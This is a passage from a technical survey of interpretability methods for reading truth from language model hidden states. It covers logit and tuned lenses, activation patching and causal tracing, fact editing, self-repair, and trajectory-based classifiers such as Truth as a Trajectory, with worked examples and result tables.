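The usual truth reading is the logit difference between "True" and "False". Let w_T and w_F be the rows of the output matrix for the two words. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels in the difference:

Δ(l) = log p(True) − log p(False) = (w_T − w_F) · Norm(h(l))

The logit lens computes a linear score from the hidden state h(l) at layer l, as a truth probe does, but its weights come from the output matrix instead of labelled statements. The tuned lens replaces h(l) with A(l)h(l) + b(l).

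Suppose a researcher gives a 32-layer model two prompts that differ in one word. One asks whether "The city of Paris is in France" is "True" or "False", and the other asks the same about "The city of Paris is in Egypt". The table shows invented readings at the last token of each prompt. Each percentage is the probability of "True" as a share of the combined probability of "True" and "False", which equals 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)).

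| Layer | Relative depth | Δ for France | Δ for Egypt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | +1.0 (73%) | +1.0 (73%) | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.50 | +1.2 (77%) | +0.8 (69%) | 0.4 |
| 24 | 0.75 | +2.5 (92%) | −0.5 (38%) | 3.0 |
| 32 | 1.00 | +3.0 (95%) | −2.0 (12%) | 5.0 |

At layer 8 the lens favours "True" equally for both sentences, so the reading does not depend on the country. At layer 16 it still favours "True" for both, but the true sentence scores slightly higher. The false sentence's score drops below zero only at layer 24. The gap between the scores is a better guide than their sign, because a constant preference for "True" cancels out of it. The gap shows that the sentences start to separate by layer 16, before the sign changes. With many pairs of sentences, the AUROC at each layer shows whether a gap as small as 0.4 is reliable.

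The other common reading compares the right answer with a chosen wrong one. After "The city of Paris is in", the logit for "France" minus the logit for "Egypt" measures which of the two answers the model favours. This reading concerns whether the answer is correct, whereas Δ measures the model's tendency to output "True". The result also depends on the wrong answer chosen, since the difference might be smaller with "Italy" than with "Egypt". A positive difference doesn't make "France" the top prediction, because both countries might have tiny probabilities in an early layer. The right answer's rank is therefore worth reporting as well.

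A model may also spread the probability of one answer over several tokens, such as "True", "true" and "TRUE". Adding their probabilities before taking the logarithm keeps a shift between spellings from being counted as a different answer.

Researchers can also decode the hidden state within a layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, does this before attention and again before the MLP to find where the correct answer loses support.

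### Truth that the output layer cannot decode

Because Δ depends on only one direction, a lens can miss truth information that a probe would find. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, true statements are at (0, 1), false ones are at (0, −1), and w_T − w_F points along the first coordinate. A probe separates the statements perfectly, but the logit lens gives Δ = 0 for all of them. If a later layer copies the second coordinate into the first, the lens shows the truth signal only from that layer on.

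A tuned lens could find this signal earlier, because its matrix can do the copying. But it learns to copy only if the second coordinate helps predict the final output. If the prompt asks the model to continue a story and the next word doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, training doesn't push the lens to make truth visible. More generally, *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

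The token position matters for the same reason. A probe can detect a truth signal at the full stop that ends a statement, but a lens has to be applied where the answer should come, after a prompt that asks whether the statement is true.

### Does the tuned lens show answers too early?

The tuned lens also has the opposite problem. It might show a verdict before the model has computed it, because the lens is trained to match the model's final prediction. For a given hidden state, or a group of states that the lens can't distinguish, the single distribution q that minimizes the average of D(p_final‖q) is the average of p_final. An ideal lens would therefore show the expected final prediction given the information at that layer. The *Tuned Lens* documentation calls this "the best prediction that can be made from the model's intermediate representations".

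In the table, the final probabilities of "True" are 95% and 12%. If nothing in layer 8 distinguished the two sentences, an ideal lens trained on an equal mix of them would give "True" about 54% for both. Suppose instead that layer 8 encodes only that Paris and France often occur together, and that the model eventually answers "True" for 90% of such pairs. The ideal lens would show 90%, even if the model doesn't compare the sentence with stored facts about Paris until layer 15. An actual tuned lens is less flexible because it has one affine map per layer, and ordinary text contains few true-or-false questions from which to learn this shortcut.

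The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared both lenses with their own Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens replaces the learned matrix with a measured one,

J(l) = E[∂h_final / ∂h(l)]

which records how small changes at layer l affect the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. On a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to get from Mars to its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" but was unreadable below a relative depth of 0.58. The tuned lens had "red" on top from a depth of 0.38 onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers.

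Gurnee and colleagues chose that prompt to illustrate the problem, but they also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and they measured how highly each lens ranked that concept. The tuned lens did worse than the other two, although it was the best at predicting the model's next token at every depth. It recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, where the readings were taken at a full stop or a line break and the next token carries little information about the concept.

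They also found that, over roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity. Its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector b(l), and they conclude that it was ignoring the input. More precisely, the correction ignores the input. For a truth reading, the numerator of Δ becomes

u · h(l) + u · b(l)

where u is w_T − w_F with the normalisation's learned constants included. The second term is the same for every sentence. It can make the lens match the model's usual answers better, but it can't help separate true sentences from false ones. At those depths the tuned lens should therefore have about the same AUROC as the logit lens, apart from differences in how the normalisation scales each sentence.

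Some evidence suggests that the tuned lens does more than anticipate the output. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* follows a model as it completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". With the logit lens, the steps towards "worst" appeared only at layers 9 to 11. With a tuned lens, they appeared about six layers earlier, with an MLP unit at layer 3 promoting "worst" and one at layer 5 decoding to "opposite". The early "worst" could be the lens skipping ahead to the output, especially for such a famous sentence. But "opposite" isn't the next word, so a lens that only anticipated the output would be unlikely to show it.

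The causal tests by Belrose and colleagues make it less likely that the tuned lens relies on information the model doesn't use, but they don't show when the model reaches its answer. In the Paris example, the model could record the association between Paris and France at layer 8 but not form its verdict until layer 15. Erasing that record would still change both the lens's output at layer 8 and the final verdict. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on the multi-step prompts, erasing the Jacobian lens's directions for intermediate concepts changed the output about twice as much as erasing the other lenses' directions. So the directions that best predict an answer may not be the ones most involved in producing it.

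The Jacobian lens isn't yet a dependable replacement. In a failed replication on GPT-2, its best configuration had a median rank of about 400 in early layers, roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens's. But nostalgebraist developed the logit lens on GPT-2, so the comparison may be unusually favourable to it.

An early answer under the tuned lens is weak evidence that the model has reached a truth judgment by that layer. It is safer to conclude only that the answer is predictable from that layer onward. The logit lens has the opposite problem, since it can show an answer well after the information is present. If both lenses separate true from false sentences at the same layer, neither problem alone is likely to explain the result.

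### What a sequence of lens readings retains

A lens reduces thousands of numbers per layer to a few probabilities, but the combined readings from all layers can still contain a lot of unrelated information. *What do your logits know?* measured this in three models that take both images and text. The models received images of scenes with coloured objects and answered questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?". The paper then tested how well linear probes could predict properties of the scene from the hidden states, from the tuned lens's "yes" and "no" logits at every layer, or from the final logits alone.

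The table shows how accurately the probes predicted the colour of the object in question. There were eight colours, so guessing gives about 0.12.

| Information given to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| "Yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| "Yes" and "no" at the end only | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
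| Same number of values, all from the final logits | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The "yes" and "no" logits contain a good deal of information about colour when followed through the layers, but almost none at the final layer alone. Some questions named the colour, but the logits across layers also retained information about properties that the question hadn't mentioned. When the probes received the logits for about a dozen spellings of "yes" and "no" at every layer, their accuracy on colour rose to between 0.78 and 0.84, close to the accuracy obtained from the full hidden state.

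A classifier trained on lens readings can therefore score well by detecting something other than truth. It might pick up the topic or wording of factual statements, just as a probe on hidden states can. In the last row of the table, the 80 largest final logits predicted colour better than a sequence of two logits over 40 layers, which also contains 80 numbers. A fair test should compare lens readings with the same number of values from the final layer.

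Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, looked at correctness directly. They had models answer questions from TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and trained classifiers to predict which answers were right. The inputs were lens measurements from all layers, such as the rank of the chosen token and the entropy (spread) of the predicted distribution. For the three Llama models with published tuned lenses, the AUROCs were:

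| Model | TriviaQA, logit lens | TriviaQA, tuned lens | MMLU, logit lens | MMLU, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.760 |

The tuned lens scored slightly lower than the logit lens in all six comparisons. When Liu and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each layer for TriviaQA, neither lens was consistently better. They suggest that the tuned lens's affine map only shifts and rescales information already there. A lens that predicts the model's answer more accurately is not necessarily better at predicting whether that answer is right, because it is trained to match the model's answers whether those answers are right or wrong.

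## What does activation patching add to probes and lenses?

Probes and lenses only read a hidden state. Activation patching replaces it with the state from another run, which tests whether the state affects the model's answer.

### Three runs and a map

The method needs two prompts that differ as little as possible but lead to different answers. Suppose both ask for "True" or "False". The clean prompt contains "The city of Paris is in France" and the corrupted one "The city of London is in France". They must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

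1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the value at one layer and token with the saved clean one.

The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and token and plots the results as a layer-by-token map. For 20 tokens and 32 layers, that takes 640 runs.

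The usual score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes. With Δ as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", the recovered effect is

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

If Δ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch, then R = 4.5/6, so the patch recovers 75% of the effect.

Some parts of the map are fixed in advance. Tokens before the city's name have the same hidden states in both runs, so patching them does nothing. At layer 0 the prompts differ only at the name, so patching the name recovers 100%. At the last layer only the final token determines the answer, so patching that token also recovers 100%. The rest of the map shows which layers and tokens carry the difference from the name to the answer.

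### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Activation patching can test whether a state is enough to restore the answer, by copying it from the clean run into the corrupted run. It can also test whether the answer depends on a state, by replacing that state in the clean run with its corrupted version. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first method denoising and the second noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

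In the example, restoring one state recovered 75% of the gap. Suppose inserting the corrupted state at the same place in the clean run lowers Δ only from 4 to 3, which is 17% of the gap. That state is nearly enough to produce the answer but hardly necessary, most likely because another route carries the same information.

Restoring a component can also leave the output unchanged even when that component carries relevant information. Suppose two attention heads (the units of an attention block) each bring information about the city to the final token, and the model answers "True" only if both indicate a match. Restoring one head then has no effect, while breaking either one destroys the answer. If one matching head is enough, restoring either recovers the answer and breaking one has no effect. In the first case, the restored head did carry the relevant information, although *PatchLens* describes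 an unchanged output as evidence that it was encoded elsewhere.

Heimersheim and Nanda also use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. You can find both parts by breaking the circuit piece by piece, but restoring clean activations one at a time reveals only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects everything the clean run computed before it. So a successful restoration at layer 15 may depend on computation in earlier layers.

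### Patching true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark gave the model two example statements with their verdicts, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the prompt again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time. For each copied state, they recorded the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

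The swaps that mattered in LLaMA-2-13B fell into three groups: the city's name, the end of the statement and the final token of the prompt. The states over the name probably encode which city it is. When Marks and Tegmark applied the output layer directly to the states over the final token, the top tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE", so the logit lens and patching agree there. The name and final-token groups both lie near the corners where the set-up guarantees an effect.

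The middle group is more informative. It covers "Canada" and the full stop, which are the same in both prompts, yet swapping their states changed the model's verdict. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that these states store the truth of the whole statement, so they trained their probes on them.

However, a swap transfers everything in the hidden state that differs between the two runs, including the fact that the sentence is about Toronto and perhaps that Toronto and Canada often occur together. A later layer could compute the verdict from the city's identity. One way to check would be to insert the full stop's state from a true sentence about Paris and France into the Chicago run. If the state carried only the city's identity, the model would compare Paris with Canada and should still answer "FALSE".

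### Moving the state along one direction

Marks and Tegmark narrowed the intervention differently, by adding a probe's truth direction to the hidden states in the middle group. They scaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's score for the average false training statement to its score for the average true one. The table includes the two scores given earlier for false Spanish translations and adds scores for more training sets, a larger model and the change from true to false. As before, 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change of verdict.

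| Training text | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
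| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means moved the verdict far more than the other directions. In the 70B model, the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression was slightly better at turning true verdicts into false ones. More varied training data didn't always help. For number comparisons in the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the translations, but the false-to-true effect of the difference of means fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

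The last row complicates the claim that these directions represent truth. That direction was trained on nonfactual text labeled only by whether the final token was likely, yet it made the model treat false statements as true almost as well as the direction from city statements did (0.70 against 0.77). Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among these translations, though they list the result as one they can't fully explain. The correlation is −0.89 on negated translations, so repeating the intervention there would help separate truth from probability.

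A related method swaps only the part of the state that lies along a direction v:

h_patched = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B are the projections of the two runs' states onto v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can change the answer through a pathway that neither run normally uses. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second, but it is 0 for both prompts. State A is (1, 0), state B is (−1, 0), and v points diagonally, along (1, 1)/√2. The swap turns B into (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active and changes the answer, although it played no part in either original run.

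Makelov and colleagues found this problem inside MLP blocks, whose output matrix maps many directions to zero. They argue that it is less likely in the residual stream, where Marks and Tegmark intervened.

A truth probe's score can also be traced back to individual tokens in the prompt. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits every hidden state into one part per input token and follows the parts through the layers, keeping the attention weights and MLP activations fixed. The parts add up exactly to the original state, so the probe's score can be written as a sum of contributions from each token. The method takes one pass instead of hundreds.

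Hong and colleagues tested their method on prompts containing misinformation, which cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of factual completions from 60.6% to 3.3%. Masking the tokens that contributed most to an "untruthful" score restored accuracy to 59.2%, while masking the tokens whose own hidden states a probe classified as untruthful restored it to only 16.0%. On multiple-choice questions, though, the probe-based masking did better in both Qwen2 models. The token contributions add up exactly to the score, but they depend on the rule the researchers chose for dividing each neuron's output among the tokens.

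### Causal tracing and the choice of corruption

Causal tracing, an influential form of patching, uses random noise instead of a second prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject, restored clean values in one part of the network, and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues found the decisive states at the subject's last token in the middle layers, a result that shaped later accounts of how models recall facts.

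The sharpness of that peak depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, once with noise and once by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with replacement. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

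They suspect that noise puts the model into states that didn't occur in training, and they found some evidence for this in a smaller GPT-2 model. The task was to complete sentences such as "John gave a book to" with the correct one of two names. On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the name gave the correct name an average weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas swapping the names preserved the pattern but reversed the names' roles. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak, though; replacement did on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

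Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers separately and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of patching them together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. A peak plotted at layer 16 therefore reflects the effect of restoring the whole window, whose layers may work together.

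Patching also lets the researcher control what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model stores the language. This control is incomplete for a statement's truth, because a researcher can't make a true statement false without also changing a word. Replacing the city in some statements and the country in others makes it less likely that one word explains the whole effect.

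### How the metric changes the map

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of metric can change which token looks important. When they replaced the subject, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens as measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as measured by the logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by the logit difference.

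Probability exaggerates changes near the point where the answer flips. If only "True" and "False" compete, raising Δ from −1 to 1 lifts the probability of "True" from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 lifts the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%, although the patch adds 2 to Δ in both cases. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right answer had a probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompt. No patch could lower it by more than that, so a head that clearly harmed performance did not show up in this metric.

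Both papers prefer the logit difference, but a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. In the example above, suppose a patch disrupts the model and leaves "True" and "False" equally likely. Δ rises from −2 to 0, which counts as a recovered effect of 33% even though the patch restored no information about truth. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately, since a real restoration should raise "True", not just lower "False".

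### Components that compensate

Disabling a component may barely change a model's output because later components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured what every later layer then contributed to the original top answer. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing an attention layer that adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would lower the final logit by only about 0.3.

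Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation in several model families when they removed single attention heads on general text. The compensation was usually partial, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the effect lost by removing the head.

In the study most relevant to truth, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) patched individual neurons while four models judged statements "True" or "False". Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The researchers set one or two MLP neurons to the values those neurons took on the partner statement, then measured the margin by which the model favoured the right verdict, summed over both statements.

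| Model | Layers of the swapped neurons | Margin before | Margin after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 28 and 33 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22 and 24 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 55% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19 and 20 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 57% |

That is a large effect for so few neurons, but the percentages are shares of the distance to a neutral verdict. Swapping everything would move the margin twice that distance, from 7.78 to −7.78 in Llama's case. Measured as recovered effect, the swaps therefore cover only 26% to 28% of the gap, and the models still favoured the right verdict on average.

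Ahmad and colleagues then asked why other neurons seem to compensate. They varied the strength λ of the signal in the swapped neurons, from 1 in the normal run to −1 after a full swap, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them the contribution followed roughly a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

and for 52 of those the slope γ was negative. Such a component pulls against the main signal even in an undamaged model. When the signal weakens, so does the pull, and the result looks like a repair. On this account no backup switches on. The lines also predicted strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. But they selected the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

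The study also kept only pairs of statements that the model classified correctly. The model therefore answered "True" to every true statement in the data, so the swapped neurons may encode its tendency to output "True" rather than the truth of the statement. The Llama neuron fits this interpretation because it directly promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false".

### Does patching show where to edit a fact?

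If patching finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME, an editing method that rewrites part of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, as their average tracing results had suggested, and they offered this as confirmation of causal tracing.

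Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing effects predict editing success for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. At ROME's default layer, 6, the tracing effect correlated at −0.13 with edit success, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

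This may partly be a ceiling effect. The average edit achieved 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods and with stricter measures, such as whether the edit carried over to rephrased prompts. Even when they designed the edit to resemble tracing, by making the model produce the right answer from a noised prompt, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

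They still think tracing shows where the model carries factual information during a run. Editing, in their view, depends on where a change can override that information, and many layers allow that. Makelov and colleagues add a mechanism by showing that an edit like ROME's is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

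Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the dispute to truthfulness. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and had made its answers more truthful by shifting those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch found that, with the same simple shifts, the chosen heads did much better than random ones. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training all the attention output weights. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, each of 5 was enough on its own, and none of the 5 had a high probe accuracy.

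This result counts against treating a successful edit, including the shifts along truth directions described above, as proof of location. It is weaker evidence against swapping whole hidden states between natural prompts, because the model produces those states itself, while an optimized edit can set any value that works.

### What a patching peak says about a layer

Suppose the map for a true and a false statement shows a strong effect at the full stop from layer 8 to layer 15. For these prompts, the hidden states there carry enough of the difference between the statements to shift the verdict. The effect doesn't show that any of those layers computed the verdict, because a hidden state contains what all earlier layers have added. To find out what layer 12 itself contributes, a researcher has to patch the output of its attention or MLP block alone. Even this only shows where information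 becomes causally effective during a run, which *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes from the parameters the information comes from.

The band begins where the difference has reached the full stop and ends where later tokens have already received the information they use. From layer 16 on, swapping the full stop's state would change the output little, though a probe might still separate true from false there almost perfectly. A probe's best layer can therefore differ from the layer where patching has the strongest effect, without either measurement being wrong.

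The researcher needs more than one pair of prompts to call the difference "truth". The same layers should also matter when the country changes instead of the city, and on negated statements, where the more familiar wording is the false one.

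## How do trajectory methods score the path between layers?

Trajectory methods turn the whole sequence of hidden states, or the steps between them, into a score for whether a text is true or an answer is correct. They don't change the hidden states, whereas activation patching changes them one at a time. Trajectory methods differ mainly in how much of the path they keep. Some reduce each layer to a single number, while TaT, the method from Damirchi and colleagues' *Truth as a Trajectory*, keeps every step of every token.

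### Measuring a path

Damirchi and colleagues derive several measures from the displacement, d(l) = h(l+1) − h(l), using names from physics and treating the layer number as time:

- Velocity is the length of a step, v(l) = ‖d(l)‖.
- Acceleration is the change in velocity, a(l) = v(l) − v(l−1).
- Directional curvature is the cosine of the angle between successive steps, c(l) = d(l)·d(l−1) / (‖d(l)‖ ‖d(l−1)‖).
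- Arc length is the total distance travelled, S = Σ v(l).

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4), then to (7, 7), and finally to (7, 5).

| Step | Displacement | Velocity | Acceleration | Directional curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | | |
| 2 | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | −3 | −0.60 |

The arc length is 12, although the endpoint is only 8.6 from the start.

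The name "directional curvature" is misleading, because the value is 1 when the path continues straight and −1 when it reverses. Damirchi and colleagues describe high values as abrupt turns, but their formula gives abrupt turns low values. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − c(l) instead, so that sharper turns have higher values.

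All four measures depend only on lengths and angles. If you flip the sign of the second coordinate in the example, the path ends at (7, −5), but the velocities, accelerations, curvatures and arc length stay the same. If true and false statements followed mirror-image paths, with true ones moving up along that coordinate and false ones moving down, these measures couldn't distinguish them, even though a linear probe could separate them perfectly.

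### How well the simple measures work

Damirchi and colleagues tested the measures on four question sets. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question followed by one candidate answer, and looked for rules based on each measure that would tell right answers from wrong ones. They chose the rules knowing the right answers, so the results are optimistic. Even so, no measure matched the model's own accuracy on all four sets. Velocity did best and beat the model on some of them. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent. Using only the answer's tokens, only the last token, or an average over tokens gave worse results.

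A single distance between two layers does no better. *PARALLAX* includes the HalluShift method, which computes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states at relative depths of 0.60 and 0.85. In Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.52 on five of six data sets. On the sixth, HaluBench, it was 0.31, and reversing the score would raise it to 0.69. The distance therefore contains some information on HaluBench, but a user would have to know in advance to reverse the score.

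Similar measures are more useful when a classifier learns a separate weight for each layer. Eusebi and colleagues computed eleven of them per layer, including the angle between each update and the path's endpoint, and trained a sparse linear classifier to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared the classifier with the probability the model gives its chosen answer. For each method, they ranked questions by confidence and averaged the error rates among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on. The classifier had a lower average error rate in 41 of 45 combinations of model and data set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 22.7% with the classifier and 26.5% with the model's probability on MMLU, and 21.1% and 42.2% on a set of summaries.

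This result doesn't contradict the negative ones, because the classifier also received the model's answer probability and was trained and tested on the same data set each time. It shows that the shape of a path can add information beyond that probability when labelled examples from the same task are available, but not that one rule works for every task. The method also follows only the MLP updates, so it ignores everything the attention blocks add.

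### How Truth as a Trajectory works

TaT keeps the direction of every step. To score a candidate answer, it does the following:

1. Append the candidate to the question and run the model once on the combined text.
2. Save the hidden state of every token after every layer, and subtract successive layers to get the displacements.
3. Put the displacements in one long sequence, with all the layers of the first token, then all the layers of the second, and so on.
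4. Feed the sequence to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one vector at a time and updates a memory of fixed size.
5. Convert the final memory into a probability that the candidate is right.

A text of 40 tokens in a 32-layer model gives 1,280 steps of 4,096 numbers each. The LSTM has 4.76 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe, and adds about 16% to the model's running time. The candidates come from the data set, so TaT predicts whether a text given to the model is correct, rather than the model's own answer.

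Damirchi and colleagues use displacements because hidden states contain a lot of persistent information about the words in the prompt, and subtracting one layer from the next removes what the two share. They hope this leaves the reasoning process without the vocabulary. However, every hidden state is the embedding plus the displacements up to that layer, so the displacements lack only the embedding, and an LSTM can learn to add up its inputs. Differencing may make some patterns easier to learn, but it removes very little information.

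### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Damirchi and colleagues compared TaT with a linear probe on the candidate's last token at the middle layer. They trained both classifiers on one data set and tested them on eight others, then repeated this for eight different training sets. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, TaT averaged 79.3% on the other data sets and the probe 70.5%. The table shows these results by test set, and its last column gives TaT's average lead over the probe on each test set across all the other training sets.

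| Test set | Probe, trained on ARC-Challenge | TaT, trained on ARC-Challenge | Lead | Average lead, all training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 55.5 | 96.9 | +41.4 | +19.7 |
| StoryCloze | 66.0 | 82.6 | +16.6 | +23.7 |
| SocialIQA | 65.5 | 75.5 | +10.0 | −1.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.1 | 85.3 | +5.2 | +12.1 |
| HellaSwag | 70.4 | 73.9 | +3.5 | −2.5 |
| CosmosQA | 73.3 | 74.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.6 | 72.5 | −2.1 | −6.2 |
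| OpenBookQA | 78.6 | 73.6 | −5.0 | −0.6 |

BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accounts for 5.2 of the 8.8 points. Without it, the lead is 4.2. The BoolQ score is also strange, because TaT reached 96.9% after training on science questions but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. The model answered 83.8% of the questions correctly when given five worked examples. A classifier that had learned a general sign of truth shouldn't score 12 points higher on a task it has never seen than one trained on that task. The format of the BoolQ questions and answers may reveal the correct answer.

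The pattern is similar across all the training sets. TaT beat the probe every time on BoolQ and StoryCloze, a task about choosing the right ending to a story. On the other seven test sets, it won 23 comparisons and lost 26, but led by 0.8 points on average. Its largest loss was 16.5 points, when it was trained on SocialIQA and tested on CommonsenseQA, although Damirchi and colleagues describe its losses as few and marginal. The published abstract of *Truth as a Trajectory* is worded more cautiously than the preprint's, with "structural patterns" instead of "geometric invariants".

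After training on BoolQ, TaT averaged 53.0% on the other data sets and the probe 50.6%. The paper doesn't state how it scored answers, so it's unclear how these figures compare with chance. If each candidate was judged separately on a balanced set, both are close to chance. If the highest-scoring of four candidates was picked, chance is 25%, and both methods beat it on most of the sets.

### Does the gain come from more layers or more tokens?

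The probe uses one token at one layer, whereas TaT uses every token at every layer. Damirchi and colleagues ran several reduced versions of TaT that help to separate the effects of these two differences. For each training set, the table gives average accuracy on the eight unseen data sets.

| What the classifier sees | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token, middle layer (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
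| All tokens, middle layer | 70.4 | 70.8 | |
| Final token, all layers | 73.7 | 76.1 | |
| All tokens, all layers (full TaT) | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| The same, without the order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
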